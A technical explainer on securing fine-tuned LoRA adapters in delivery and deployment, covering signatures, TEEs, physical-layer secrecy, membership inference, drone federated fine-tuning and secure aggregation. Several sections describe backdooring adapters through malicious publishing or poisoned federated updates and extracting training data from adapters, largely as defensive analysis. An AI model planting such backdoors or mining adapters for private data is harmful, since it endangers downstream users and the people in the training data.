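# Protecting fine-tuned model modules from theft and tampering during delivery and deployment

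## What a fine-tuned module is, and where it can be stolen or altered

A fine-tuned module is a set of neural-network parameters that adapts a large pre-trained model (the base model) to a particular task and is distributed separately from it. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a network learns in training that determine its output for any input. A module can be a few retrained layers or an adapter, which is a compact record of how the base model's weights should change. Producers send modules to other machines, or nodes, such as servers, base stations, phones and drones. They also publish them on model hubs, which are public sites such as Hugging Face where anyone can download models.

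During delivery and deployment, other people may copy a module, alter it or replace it with a different file. Some defences come from ordinary computer security, such as encryption, digital signatures and protected hardware. Others depend on the mathematics of the modules.

### Fine-tuning and the LoRA update

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on new examples, such as medical questions with good answers. Full fine-tuning may change every weight and produces a new model as large as the old one. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, each task requires storing another 350 GB. A producer can instead retrain some layers and freeze the rest, which yields a module made of whole layers. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which freezes the entire base model and trains a small addition to it.

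Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. A matrix W with d rows and k columns turns a list of k numbers, x, into a list of d numbers, Wx. LoRA replaces W with

W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, the rank, is much smaller than d and k. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can add entry by entry, but every row of BA is a mixture of the same r rows of A. This restricts the changes that an adapter can express. Hu and colleagues guessed that useful changes mostly have this simple form, and on GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two could be enough where the full rank was 12,288. Training starts with B at zero, so that the adapter at first changes nothing, and then adjusts only B and A. The usual implementation also multiplies BA by a constant, α/r, which the formulas here absorb into B.

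The two thin matrices hold r(d + k) numbers, compared with dk in the full matrix (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, the adapter has 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 numbers, while the full matrix has about 16.8 million, or 128 times as many. The ratio is usually larger over a whole model, because producers often adapt only some of the matrices. Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix in GPT-3 at rank 4 and cut the file for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. For Llama-2-7B, an openly available model with seven billion weights, *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports about 10 MB for the adapter and 14 GB for the full model.

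An adapter in Hugging Face's format is stored as a folder with a weights file and a small configuration file. The configuration includes the rank, the constant α and the list of matrices to adapt. Someone who doubles α in the configuration doubles the adapter's effect without changing the weights, so a check that covers only the weights file will miss it.

### One change, endlessly many files

The matrices B and A are not the only pair that produces a given change. Take any invertible r by r matrix M, replace B with BM, and replace A with M⁻¹A. Then

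(BM)(M⁻¹A) = B(MM⁻¹)A = BA.

The simplest case is to multiply every entry of B by some number and divide every entry of A by the same number. With r = 1, let B be the column (1, 2) and A the row (3, 4). Their product has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). Using the number 10 changes B to (10, 20) and A to (0.3, 0.4), and their product is the same. At rank 16, M has 256 entries, and almost any values for them leave the product unchanged.

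The choice between equivalent pairs of B and A hardly matters while one machine trains one adapter. Chen, Liu and Zhu (2026) pointed out in *Beyond Factor Aggregation* that it starts to matter once nodes send B and A to each other. If a server averages the matrices it receives, the result depends on which equivalent pair each node sent, even though the changes themselves are the same. *GPart* (2026) states the general rule that a quantity that varies between equivalent pairs is a property of the representation and not of the adapter. A reliable comparison of adapters should therefore use the products BA, as *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) does.

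A thief who picks M at random gets a file in which practically every number differs from the original, yet the model behaves the same apart from rounding error. A byte-by-byte comparison would not reveal the copy. If the owner had hidden a mark in the individual entries of B or A, it would probably be lost, but a mark in the product BA would survive.

### Separate and merged deployment

A node can keep the adapter separate and compute Wx + BAx for each input. This takes a little extra time but lets the operator swap adapters quickly, or apply different adapters to different users' requests in one batch. The node can instead merge the adapter by adding BA to W once and storing the sum W′. It then runs an ordinary model with no extra delay.

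A separate adapter is a file that its owner can encrypt, a user can check against the original, and an operator can remove. Merging it into the base model leaves only a full-size model, so a signature on the adapter no longer corresponds to any file that the node runs.

An adapter can still be recovered after it is merged into the base model. Hu and colleagues noted that an operator can recover the base weights W by subtracting BA from the merged weights W′. Similarly, anyone who has the merged model and a public copy of the base model can compute W′ − W = BA, then use standard matrix methods to split the result into a usable pair of thin matrices. Rounding in the stored weights makes the recovered copy inexact, more so where the change is small compared with W.

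### What there is to protect

Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a guide for people who write Internet standards, treat security as several goals that a system can meet or miss separately. Applied to modules, three of them matter most:

- Confidentiality: unauthorised parties cannot read or use the module.
- Integrity: nobody has changed the module since its producer released it.
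- Authenticity: the module really comes from the producer whose name it carries.

Integrity gives little protection without authenticity, since an attacker's own file can also arrive unchanged. Confidentiality is not always necessary. A free adapter on a public hub isn't secret, but its users still need to know who made it and whether anyone has altered it since. A company that sells a module to run on customers' phones needs all three.

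The research organisation RAND (2024) studied the theft of the most advanced models and argued for guarding weights in particular. Weights condense the data, computing power and engineering that went into training, and a thief who has them needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. If a module's base model is public, the thief can get the architecture from there. RAND also noted that the largest models take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. A 10 MB adapter lacks this protection because it is small enough to email. RAND did not cover tampering, which is a large part of the problem for modules because nodes routinely load files made by strangers.

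### The path and its adversaries

| Place | Adversary | What the adversary can do | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | Malicious publisher | Release a module with harmful behaviour already in it | The safety of those who install it |
| Hub or server | Intruder | Copy private modules, replace published ones | Confidentiality, integrity, authenticity |
| Network | Eavesdropper | Record the module in transit | Confidentiality |
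| Network | Interceptor | Alter, replace, block or resend it | Integrity, authenticity |
| Node's storage and memory | Device owner | Copy the file, read or change the weights in use | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Running service | Paying customer | Collect answers and train an imitation | The module's commercial value |

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) distinguishes attackers by what they can access, such as the training data, the weights or a company's fine-tuning service. A malicious publisher doesn't need access to the victim's data or machines and can wait for people to download the adapter and merge it. The adapter may contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. It would still meet the definition of integrity above, because users receive exactly the file that the producer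 released.

Network attackers differ mainly in whether they only read traffic or also write it. Eavesdroppers only read it, which is easy over radio because the signal goes out in all directions and anyone within range needs only a suitable receiver. An interceptor has to get between the two ends or forge traffic, but can do more than an eavesdropper. Even an interceptor who cannot read a message may record it and send it again later, which Rescorla and Korver call a replay attack. Replaying a module delivery could put an old version with a known flaw back on a node that had already replaced it.

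Internet security traditionally assumes that the attacker controls the connection but that the machines at both ends are uncompromised. Rescorla and Korver describe protection as extraordinarily difficult when one of those machines is compromised. The assumption is unsafe for a module on a customer's phone, because the phone's owner may be the adversary. More modules are likely to be in this position as they move from central cloud services to personal devices and companies' own servers, a shift that Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*. They also point out that an attacker can sometimes flip bits in memory through electrical disturbance, without software permission to write there. Devices with little memory often store each weight in only four bits, so one flipped bit can change a weight by half or reverse its sign.

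A paying customer can mimic a module without access to its file by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Each request is legitimate by itself, and only this use of the collected answers is an attack. RAND lists this kind of mimicry alongside theft and copying.

### Hashing, encryption, signatures and protected hardware

A hash function computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from a file of any length. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash unpredictably, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. A user who downloads a module can compute its hash and compare it with the one the producer announced. This check works only if the announced hash is trustworthy, because an intruder who can replace a file on a hub can often replace the hash printed next to it. A hash also identifies a file rather than a behaviour, so the equivalent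 pairs (B, A) and (BM, M⁻¹A) have unrelated hashes.

Encryption uses a key to turn a file into data that look random, and only someone with the right key can recover the original. This keeps the file confidential but does not automatically protect its integrity. With some ciphers, an interceptor who flips a bit in the encrypted file flips the same bit in the decrypted one, so modern systems add a code that reveals such changes.

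Most downloads use encryption in transit. The two machines agree on temporary keys, the sender encrypts the data, and the receiver decrypts it on arrival and stores the plain file on disk. Rescorla and Korver call this channel security and illustrate it with email, which an encrypted connection protects on the way but not in the recipient's mailbox or on the mail servers it passes through. A module is similarly unprotected on the hub's disks and in the download folder on the node. The alternative is object security, in which the producer encrypts the file itself, so that it stays unreadable wherever it is stored until someone with the key opens it. (LoREnc, a scheme for phones, works on the weights instead of the whole file.) Even then, the node must ordinarily decrypt the weights to run the model, which leaves them unencrypted in its memory.

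A digital signature addresses the problem of an untrustworthy announcement. The producer hashes the module and uses a private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. An intruder in the hub can still replace the module but cannot produce a valid signature for the replacement. The OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, has a standard for signing models in this way. Users still need to obtain the right public key. An old module also keeps its valid signature, so the node needs to check a version number or date to prevent replay. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies abroad warn in their joint guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), that hashes and signatures do not cover modifications made before publication. The warning is about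 training data, but it applies equally to modules.

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are designed to protect the weights while they are in memory. A TEE is a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose memory the rest of the device is not supposed to read. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a TEE must prevent outsiders from viewing the data inside, altering those data, or altering the code that runs there. Outsiders include the operating system, the administrators and even the machine's owner. Many TEEs also support attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what code it has loaded, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A producer can check that statement before sending the key that decrypts the module. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation directly on encrypted data, would avoid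 exposing the weights at all, but the Consortium rates its speed as low.

The Consortium's stated aim is to make attacks by the machine's owner impractical or uneconomic, not to guarantee absolute security. It excludes long-term invasive attacks on the chip, such as probing with an electron microscope. Its guarantee of confidentiality also assumes that there are no usable side channels, which are indirect signs, such as power consumption or timing, from which an observer can infer what the processor is doing. Researchers have found such channels in real TEEs. A TEE also does not stop a customer from collecting the model's answers, because it has to release them to be useful.

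## Sending an adapter over a radio link that someone may be listening to

Encryption is the usual way to protect a module from eavesdroppers on a radio link. *Resource Allocation and Secure Wireless Communication* (Wang, Wang and Zhao, 2024) instead proposes physical-layer security, which relies on physical properties of the channel, such as signal strength and noise, and needs no secret key. In the proposed system, users train part of a large model on their own data and return the result by radio at a rate that, in theory, prevents an eavesdropper with a worse signal from recovering it.

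### Offsite-tuning

The system builds on a method from *Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) for training a module when neither party can share what it has. For example, a hospital could train a module for a company's model even if the company doesn't want to hand out the model and the hospital isn't allowed to hand out its records.

The model owner splits the model into a few trainable layers, A, and a frozen remainder, E. The trainable layers come from both ends of the network, which worked better than training only the last few. The owner then makes a smaller stand-in for E, called an emulator (E*), by dropping layers at regular intervals. If computing power allows, the owner also trains the emulator to imitate E's output. The user receives A and E*, trains A on the private data while E* stays fixed, and returns the trained layers, A′. The owner then replaces A with A′ in the original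 model.

Xiao and colleagues call A an adapter, as do Wang and colleagues, although A consists of complete layers rather than LoRA's two thin matrices. A user can also apply LoRA within those layers to make the returned file smaller.

The emulator has to be good enough to train against but too poor to replace the real model. For GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion weights, Xiao and colleagues trained two layers at each end and used a 16-layer emulator. These are some of the accuracies they measured:

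| Test | Full model, untuned | Emulator with tuned layers | Full model with tuned layers | Ordinary full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 23.0% | 24.0% | 28.2% | 30.0% |
| HellaSwag | 40.0% | 35.8% | 41.6% | 40.7% |
| SciQ | 83.2% | 92.7% | 93.2% | 92.5% |

How well offsite-tuning protects the owner's model depends on the task. A user who kept the emulator and never returned to the owner would have a clearly worse model on OpenBookQA and HellaSwag, but would lose only half a percentage point on SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

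### The secrecy rate

Wang and colleagues give each user a separate frequency band, so that the users' transmissions do not interfere. The link from a user to the owner's server can carry data at the rate

r = b log₂(1 + gp/(σ²b))

where b is the bandwidth in hertz, p is the transmission power, g is the fraction of that power that reaches the server, and σ² is the noise power per hertz. The term gp/(σ²b) is the signal-to-noise ratio. An eavesdropper receives the same transmission over a different path, with its own gain gₑ and noise σₑ², and so at the rate

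rₑ = b log₂(1 + gₑp/(σₑ²b)).

The secrecy rate is r − rₑ, or zero if that is negative.

This difference matters because a sender can transmit securely without a shared key as long as the intended receiver has a better channel than the eavesdropper. Aaron Wyner proved this in 1975, as the IEEE Focus Group on Physical Layer Security's *White Paper on Physical Layer Security* (2026) recounts. Roughly, the sender mixes the message with random bits. The intended receiver can decode both and discards the random bits. The eavesdropper's channel can carry only as much data as there are random bits, so the eavesdropper learns almost nothing about the message. This requires a special code, called a wiretap code, and the leak shrinks to zero only as the coded blocks become very long. Sending an ordinary file more slowly would not hide it. Wang and colleagues use the secrecy rate in their calculations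 but do not specify a wiretap code that would achieve it.

Suppose that a user has 10 MHz of bandwidth, and that the signal-to-noise ratio is 31 at the server and 3 at the eavesdropper. Then

- r = 10 × log₂(32) = 50 Mbit/s
- rₑ = 10 × log₂(4) = 20 Mbit/s
- secrecy rate = 50 − 20 = 30 Mbit/s.

A 10 MB (80-megabit) adapter takes 1.6 seconds to send at the full rate and about 2.7 seconds at the secrecy rate, so secrecy adds about one second. This delay grows steeply as the eavesdropper's reception improves. When the eavesdropper's signal-to-noise ratio is 30, the secrecy rate is below 0.5 Mbit/s and the same adapter takes almost three minutes. At 31, the eavesdropper's channel is as good as the server's and the secrecy rate is zero, which Wang and colleagues count as a failed transmission.

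Transmitting with more power helps only a little, because it also strengthens the eavesdropper's signal. Doubling the power in this example raises the ordinary rate from 50 to about 60 Mbit/s, but the secrecy rate only from 30 to about 32. The secrecy rate cannot exceed 10 × log₂(31/3), or about 34 Mbit/s, at any power. Engineers therefore try to widen the gap between the two channels, such as by using many antennas to aim the signal or by adding artificial noise that cancels out at the intended receiver. The users in Wang and colleagues' system have only one antenna each, so they cannot aim their signals this way.

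### What the optimisation trades off

For each user, the system has to choose the bandwidth, the transmission power, the number of trainable layers and the processor speeds at both ends. Wang and colleagues look for the choice with the highest ratio of utility to cost. The cost is a weighted sum of the total energy used and the delay of the slowest user. Each user's utility is proportional to

ln(1 + φ + f/fₘₐₓ + b/bₘₐₓ)

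where φ measures how much of the model the user trains, f is the speed of the user's processor and b is the bandwidth. The logarithm makes each further increase worth less than the one before.

Most choices involve a trade-off. Doubling the processor speed halves training time but quadruples the energy used for training. Training more layers raises utility but lengthens training and enlarges the upload. More transmission power shortens the upload, up to the limit described above, but uses more energy.

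Secrecy affects the result only through the upload time, which is the adapter's size divided by the secrecy rate. The optimisation finds an efficient way to send at that rate but does not account for how much secrecy an adapter needs. The utility measures the resources a user gets, not how well the finished model performs.

The problem is hard to solve exactly. Its objective is a ratio, and the secrecy rate lacks the simple curved shape that standard solvers rely on. The algorithm combines four known techniques:

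- Dinkelbach's method replaces the ratio with utility − y × cost. The solver guesses y, finds the best choice for it, sets y to the ratio that this choice achieves, and repeats until y settles.
- Alternating optimisation picks the number of layers while everything else stays fixed, then fixes the layers and picks everything else, and so on in turn.
- Fractional programming rewrites the energy of each upload, which has the secrecy rate in its denominator, in a form that is easier to optimise.
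- Successive convex approximation replaces the secrecy rate with a straight-line approximation near the current solution, solves that simpler problem, and draws a new approximation at the new solution.

Wang and colleagues compared the algorithm in simulation with an even allocation of resources. As the number of users grew, the algorithm did better by about 44% on energy and 38% on time. At a transmission power of 5 W, it reached a utility-to-cost ratio of 3.8, while the even allocation stayed below 1. However, the stated settings limit users to 0.2 W, so it is unclear how well the 5 W result applies to the system as described. The even allocation is also fairly easy to beat, because it runs every user at full power and full processor speed, and an algorithm that can turn either down has an obvious way to save energy.

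These simulations are about resource allocation and provide almost no evidence about secrecy. Wang and colleagues do not state where the eavesdropper is or what gain and noise they assumed for the eavesdropper's receiver. They also do not report the secrecy rates that users achieved or how much of an adapter leaked.

### What the design leaves open

The main difficulty is that the sender has to know how good the eavesdropper's channel is, but someone who only listens transmits nothing the sender could measure. According to the IEEE Focus Group on Physical Layer Security, the sender may be able to estimate the channel if the eavesdropper is a registered user of the same network. If the eavesdropper is an outsider, the sender may not even know they are there. The group also acknowledges that an attacker can make the sender's assumption about the channel wrong by using several antennas or a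 low-noise amplifier.

In the example above, suppose the sender assumes a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 at the eavesdropper when it is really 30. The sender still mixes in 20 Mbit/s of random bits, but the eavesdropper can now receive almost 50 Mbit/s, which is enough to learn nearly the whole adapter. Neither the user nor the server would notice. A more cautious sender could assume that every eavesdropper stays outside some boundary, such as a factory fence, and plan for the best reception possible there. This doesn't help much on a public street. It is reasonable for a guarded site, though it may leave a very low secrecy rate.

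The formulas also cover only the upload. Before that, the owner has to send A and the emulator E* to the user, and an eavesdropper who records this download gets the emulator. If they also obtained A′, they could combine the two and run the tuned emulator, which was almost as accurate on SciQ as the tuned full model.

The design does not protect integrity. Wang and colleagues mention attackers who insert themselves into a connection and change the data, but the eavesdropper they consider only listens. The server cannot tell whether A′ is what the user sent, and would plug an altered version into its full model. Some physical-layer methods address this by recognising a sender from the way the surroundings distort the signal, but they need another form of authentication at first contact to establish whose signal it is. Attackers can also actively target the physical layer itself. The focus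 group cites experiments in which an attacker diverted a transmission to the attacker's own receiver by interfering with the signals that devices use to aim their antennas.

### Encryption as the alternative

Authenticated encryption keeps the adapter secret however well an eavesdropper receives the signal, and it adds a code that reveals changes to the adapter. The code is only a few bytes long, so the 80-megabit adapter can travel at the full 50 Mbit/s and arrive in 1.6 seconds. The sender and receiver need to agree on a key and confirm each other's identity, for example with digital signatures. Neither encryption nor sending at a secrecy rate prevents someone from jamming the link.

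The best reply from physical-layer researchers is that a quantum computer could break the methods most systems use to agree on keys, as the IEEE Focus Group on Physical Layer Security points out. An eavesdropper could record an encrypted adapter today and decrypt it once such a computer exists, when an adapter trained on medical records might still be sensitive. If the adapter is sent with a wiretap code and the eavesdropper's reception is poor enough during transmission, no later computer can recover the adapter.

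Newer methods of key agreement should resist quantum computers, and the US standards agency NIST published its first standards for them in August 2024. The focus group replies that these methods may be too demanding for small wireless devices, and that their security depends on unproven assumptions about certain mathematical problems. The first objection is plausible for a battery-powered sensor but matters little here, because Wang and colleagues' simulated user has four GeForce RTX 3060 graphics cards, and a machine that can fine-tune layers of a language model can run a key exchange. The second is fair, but the physical-layer alternative depends on an assumption about the eavesdropper's equipment, which seems much easier to get wrong.

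The focus group recommends physical-layer coding as an additional layer on top of encryption, and concedes that after two decades of work the field has yet to enter standards or mainstream products. It also describes how two devices can use the channel to create a key. They measure the radio path between them, which is nearly the same in both directions but different for a listener some distance away, and turn their measurements into a shared secret. They can then encrypt the adapter as usual. For adapters this looks like a better use of the physical layer, because the channel has to supply only a few hundred secret bits instead of hiding 80 million. Key generation still has problems with active attackers, and it produces few secret bits when neither the devices nor their surroundings move.

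### What an intercepted adapter reveals about its training data

An eavesdropper who steals an adapter can use it and can also learn something about its training data. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) studies membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a record tries to determine whether it was used in training. Membership can be a serious disclosure by itself. If a clinic trained the adapter on patients with a certain disease, knowing that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

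Some earlier researchers had concluded that LoRA was largely immune to attacks that test whether a record was in the training data, since it trains so few weights. Ran and colleagues argued that this overlooked the public base model, which the adapter's metadata usually names. The attacker runs the record through the base model with and without the adapter and compares how well each version predicts the text. Fine-tuning usually improves the prediction more for records that were in the training data. The comparison also corrects for text that is easy for any model to predict. The most effective version of the attack on Llama-2 relies mainly on the least expected words in the record.

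The experiments used adapters for three base models, including Llama-2-7B, trained on 8,000 to 10,000 news articles, chatbot conversations or medical exam questions. The measure of success was AUC, the chance that the attack scores a random training record higher than a random record from outside the training data, so guessing gives 0.5. After three passes through the training data, the best attacks on Llama-2 reached 0.765 for news, 0.721 for conversations and 0.775 for medical questions. Without the base model for comparison, the medical figure was 0.689. After ten passes the AUC came close to 1, but by then the adapters had memorised their training data and performed worse on new text.

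An attack with an AUC of 0.775 gives fairly weak evidence about any one record, but that figure is an average, and the attack may identify some records much more reliably than others. The result applies directly to a LoRA adapter intercepted on its way to a node with a public base model. It applies less directly to offsite-tuning, where the eavesdropper lacks the frozen middle of the model and would have to use a recorded emulator instead. Ran and colleagues also did not test adapters made of whole layers.

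An attacker without any candidate records can still try to work out what the adapter is about. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 adapters for one small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on 18 datasets from five fields: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and fiction. A classifier then predicted the field of adapters whose datasets it had never seen. Its accuracy was 64% using the adapted model's replies to neutral prompts such as "Describe your morning routine", 61% using the model's internal activity, and 42% using simple statistics of the weight change BA, compared with 20% for guessing. With so few datasets, the uncertainty range for the weight-based result, 19% to 64%, included chance. An interceptor with the base model can run the adapter and read its output, so the lower accuracy from weights offers little protection.

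Recognising a known dataset was much easier. Once trained on other adapters from the same 18 datasets, the classifier identified the right dataset every time from the weights alone, even when Rane trained the adapters on separately drawn samples of the data. However, all of these adapters shared one training recipe. When Rane changed the rank to 64, the weight-based classifier labelled all five test adapters as medical, so an attacker who doesn't know how a producer trained an adapter would probably do worse.

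Neither encryption nor a secrecy rate hides any of this from the intended recipient. In offsite-tuning, the model owner has both the original model and the trained layers, so it can make the same before-and-after comparison as Ran and colleagues' attacker. The model owner could still test whether a particular record was among the hospital's records, even though the records never leave the hospital. A private adapter can also leak to the data owner. *VeilTune* (2026) examined cryptographic protocols that let a data owner take part in training someone else's private adapter, and found that the values revealed during training were enough for the data owner to copy the adapter. With one protocol, a data owner who only observed got a copy that agreed with the original 99.2% of the time on SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

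A user who doesn't trust the recipient therefore has to limit what the adapter learns in the first place. Ran and colleagues tried four ways of doing this on Llama-2:

- Differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence, brought the attacks down to roughly the level of guessing. It also made training 7 to 31 times slower and the adapters noticeably worse.
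- Dropout, which switches off random parts of the adapter at each training step, lowered the best AUC by up to 0.154 at a rate of 95%, with little loss of quality.
- Leaving two kinds of layer out of the fine-tuning (the "up" and "gate" layers) lowered it by 0.121 to 0.145, at some cost to the medical adapter.
- Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made almost no difference.

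## Drone swarms that exchange adapter updates during joint fine-tuning

In offsite-tuning, each user trains a module alone and returns it to the model owner. Federated fine-tuning combines the work of many nodes into one adapter. A server sends the current adapter to all nodes, and each node trains it on its own data and returns the changed version. The server averages these versions and sends out the result for the next round. Training can take dozens of rounds, and every node both receives and returns an adapter in each one, so there are many more transmissions to protect than in a single delivery.

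The raw data stay on the nodes, but the uploads can reveal them. *MineGrad* (2026) describes a malicious server that sends nodes a tampered model and recovers training examples from the gradients they return (the weight changes those examples would cause).

In *Enabling Privacy-preserving and Drop-out Resilient Federated LLM Fine-tuning*, Bao, Cheng and colleagues propose SPFF, a scheme for swarms of low-flying drones with unreliable radio links and batteries that run out. A trusted authority issues all the keys. The scheme assumes that the server follows the protocol but may try to extract information from the uploads.

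### The download

The server has to send the same weights to many drones without letting other receivers read them. SPFF uses attribute-based encryption for this. The server encrypts the weights once under a policy, and any drone whose attributes satisfy the policy can decrypt them. A policy might require a rescue drone with a thermal camera, regardless of manufacturer. SPFF's policies can't express alternatives, such as "police or fire service".

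SPFF converts the policy into a list of numbers v and the drone's attributes into a list u, so that the two match when

u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ = 0.

The server multiplies the data by a random mask. A drone uses its key to compute the mask, but the result contains an extra factor whose exponent is the sum above times a random number. If the sum is zero, the factor equals one and the drone recovers the data; otherwise, it gets unusable output.

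Bao and colleagues prove that outsiders and drones with the wrong attributes learn nothing from the encrypted download if a standard mathematical problem is hard and the attacker picks a target policy in advance. The proof doesn't cover integrity or authenticity. Anyone can encrypt with the public parameters, so an interceptor could send the drones a different model, encrypted under a policy they all satisfy. The server would have to sign its downloads to prevent this, and SPFF does not include this signature.

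### The uploads

For uploads, SPFF uses functional encryption, in which a special key lets its holder compute one chosen function of the encrypted data. The authority has a secret number s and publishes γ and γˢ. To encrypt an entry w of its adapter, a drone picks a random number ρ and sends

γ^ρ and γ^(sρ) · γ^w.

To multiply w by p, the drone's weight in the average, the server gets the key γ^(sρp) from the authority. It raises the second value to the power p and divides by the key, which leaves γ^(wp). It can then find wp by searching, as long as the range of possible values is small.

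As published, this does not hide the drone's update from the server, which knows p and can divide wp by p to get w. SPFF's formula applies the key to each drone's upload before adding the results, so the server gets every adapter separately. The key also depends on ρ, which the drone chooses for each upload, yet in SPFF the authority issues the key during set-up. The formal confidentiality proof does not cover the uploads. An eavesdropper without the key cannot read them, but ordinary encryption would provide the same protection with much less overhead.

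The server averages the adapter matrices B and A separately, which introduces an error. Suppose two drones have single-entry matrices, with B = 2 and A = 3 on one drone and B = 4 and A = 1 on the other. Their changes, BA, are 6 and 4, which average 5. But B averages 3 and A averages 2, which gives a product of 6. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this error. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) shows that attackers can also exploit this separate handling, because a server that checks B and A separately can miss a harmful product.

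### Drones that drop out

Each download after the first has a timestamp, and a drone needs a current key update to decrypt it. The authority withholds updates from drones on a revocation list, such as those that have disappeared or that the server has flagged as compromised.

The authority arranges the drones as the leaves of a binary tree so that it doesn't have to send a separate update to each one. Each drone holds key material for every branch point between its leaf and the root. If there are eight drones and the authority revokes drone 3, it broadcasts one update for drones 1 and 2, one for drone 4, and one for drones 5 to 8. Drone 3 can't use any of them. With 64 drones, revoking one takes six updates instead of 63.

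Revocation keeps a missing drone out of later rounds but does not recover its contribution to the current one. An extension, DE-SPFF, lets a drone with a failing battery hand over its task. The drone gives a nearby edge node a key that converts the encrypted download into a form another drone can open, without letting the edge node read the download. The replacement drone still has only its own data to train on.

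A third party can check that the edge node did the conversion correctly. However, the check requires the decrypted weights, so the verifier sees what the encryption was supposed to hide. Bao and colleagues nevertheless describe the verifier as a party that nobody needs to trust with sensitive data.

### What SPFF costs

Bao and colleagues ran their tests on a laptop with an Intel Core Ultra 9 processor, not on drones. They simulated 2 to 64 drones and measured these costs per round:

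| | Computing time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| Each drone | 297 seconds | 3 MB |
| Server, with 64 drones | 6,291 seconds | 585 MB |

The server's work takes about an hour and three quarters on a laptop, and a real server would be faster. The cryptography for the download is much quicker. With 50 attributes, encryption took 0.93 seconds and decryption less than half a second.

The 3 MB seems to be for a very small adapter. The paper's example is a 768 by 768 matrix at rank 8, where B and A together have 12,288 entries. If each entry becomes two encrypted values of 128 bytes, the total is almost exactly 3 MB. Unencrypted, the same entries would take up about 25 kB at 16 bits each. At this rate, a 10 MB adapter for Llama-2-7B would grow to about 1.3 GB, and encrypting it on the laptop would take around 34 hours.

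The tests do not measure how well a fine-tuned model performs or what happens when drones drop out during training. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the trusted authority is a single point of failure and that the cryptography may be too demanding for very light drones.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets a server learn the sum of the nodes' updates without learning any individual update. Suppose three drones have the values 5, 2 and 8 for one entry of an adapter. Each pair of drones agrees on a random mask between 0 and 99, which one drone adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. The masks are 40 for drones 1 and 2, 75 for drones 1 and 3, and 29 for drones 2 and 3. The drones calculate modulo 100, so results wrap around to stay between 0 and 99.

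| Drone | Calculation | Value sent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 40 + 75 = 120 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 − 40 + 29 = −9 | 91 |
| 3 | 8 − 75 − 29 = −96 | 4 |

The server adds 20, 91 and 4 to get 115, which becomes 15 modulo 100. This is the correct sum of 5, 2 and 8 because each mask is added once and subtracted once. Each value sent looks random by itself. But if the server secretly cooperated with drones 1 and 2, it could subtract their unmasked values from the sum to find drone 3's.

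A real system does the same for every entry, with a much larger modulus. Each pair of drones can generate its masks from a short shared key, so they don't need to send each other long lists of them. Masking an entry takes only additions and subtractions, which require far less computation than SPFF's encryption.

If drone 3 disappears before sending its value, its masks no longer cancel, and the server gets 20 + 91 = 111, or 11 modulo 100, instead of 7. To prepare for this, each drone can split its secret into shares and distribute them among the others, so that enough survivors can reconstruct the missing masks. But if the upload was only late, the server could then remove the masks and read it. Each drone therefore adds another mask of its own, and for any given drone the survivors help remove either that mask or the pairwise ones, but never both.

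Bao and colleagues mention this double masking in earlier work but reject secret sharing because it requires too much communication. This concern is reasonable on a poor link, but the shares are small compared with a 3 MB upload.

### Poisoned updates

A server that can recover only the sum of the updates cannot easily detect a harmful one. If drone 3 used 58 instead of 8, it would send 54, which looks as random as 4. The total would be 65, which would not show which drone was responsible, or even that anything was wrong. SPFF has a related gap, because it provides for revoking drones that send deceptive parameters but gives no method for detecting them.

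Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, measured how much damage malicious nodes can do. Ten nodes trained LoRA adapters together for 20 rounds, with up to four of them trying to plant a backdoor. The malicious nodes added examples with a trigger to their training data and enlarged their updates by 20%. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat across five kinds of trigger, when the attackers wanted negative replies:

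| Defence | Attack success rate | Malicious nodes caught | Honest nodes excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44–92% | – | – |
| FLAME | 49–88% | 8–31% | 40–61% |
| FreqFed | 53–94% | 1–45% | 42–62% |
| FedGraph | 0% | 92.5–100% | 0–5% |

FLAME and FreqFed are older defences that group similar updates and exclude the outliers. They gave little protection here and often removed honest nodes, because honest nodes have different data and so produce varied updates, while malicious nodes share a goal and produce similar ones. To address this, FedGraph links two nodes if the cosine similarity of their updates exceeds 0.8, describes each node by its position in the resulting network, and excludes nodes whose positions are unusual.

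FedGraph was less successful in some other tests. One attack meant to make Llama answer harmful requests still succeeded 21% of the time, and one meant to make it refuse harmless requests succeeded 18% of the time. The models also seem to have been poor at their ordinary task. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model chooses between at each step, was 353 with FedGraph and over 100,000 with the other methods. A working language model of this size normally scores far lower.

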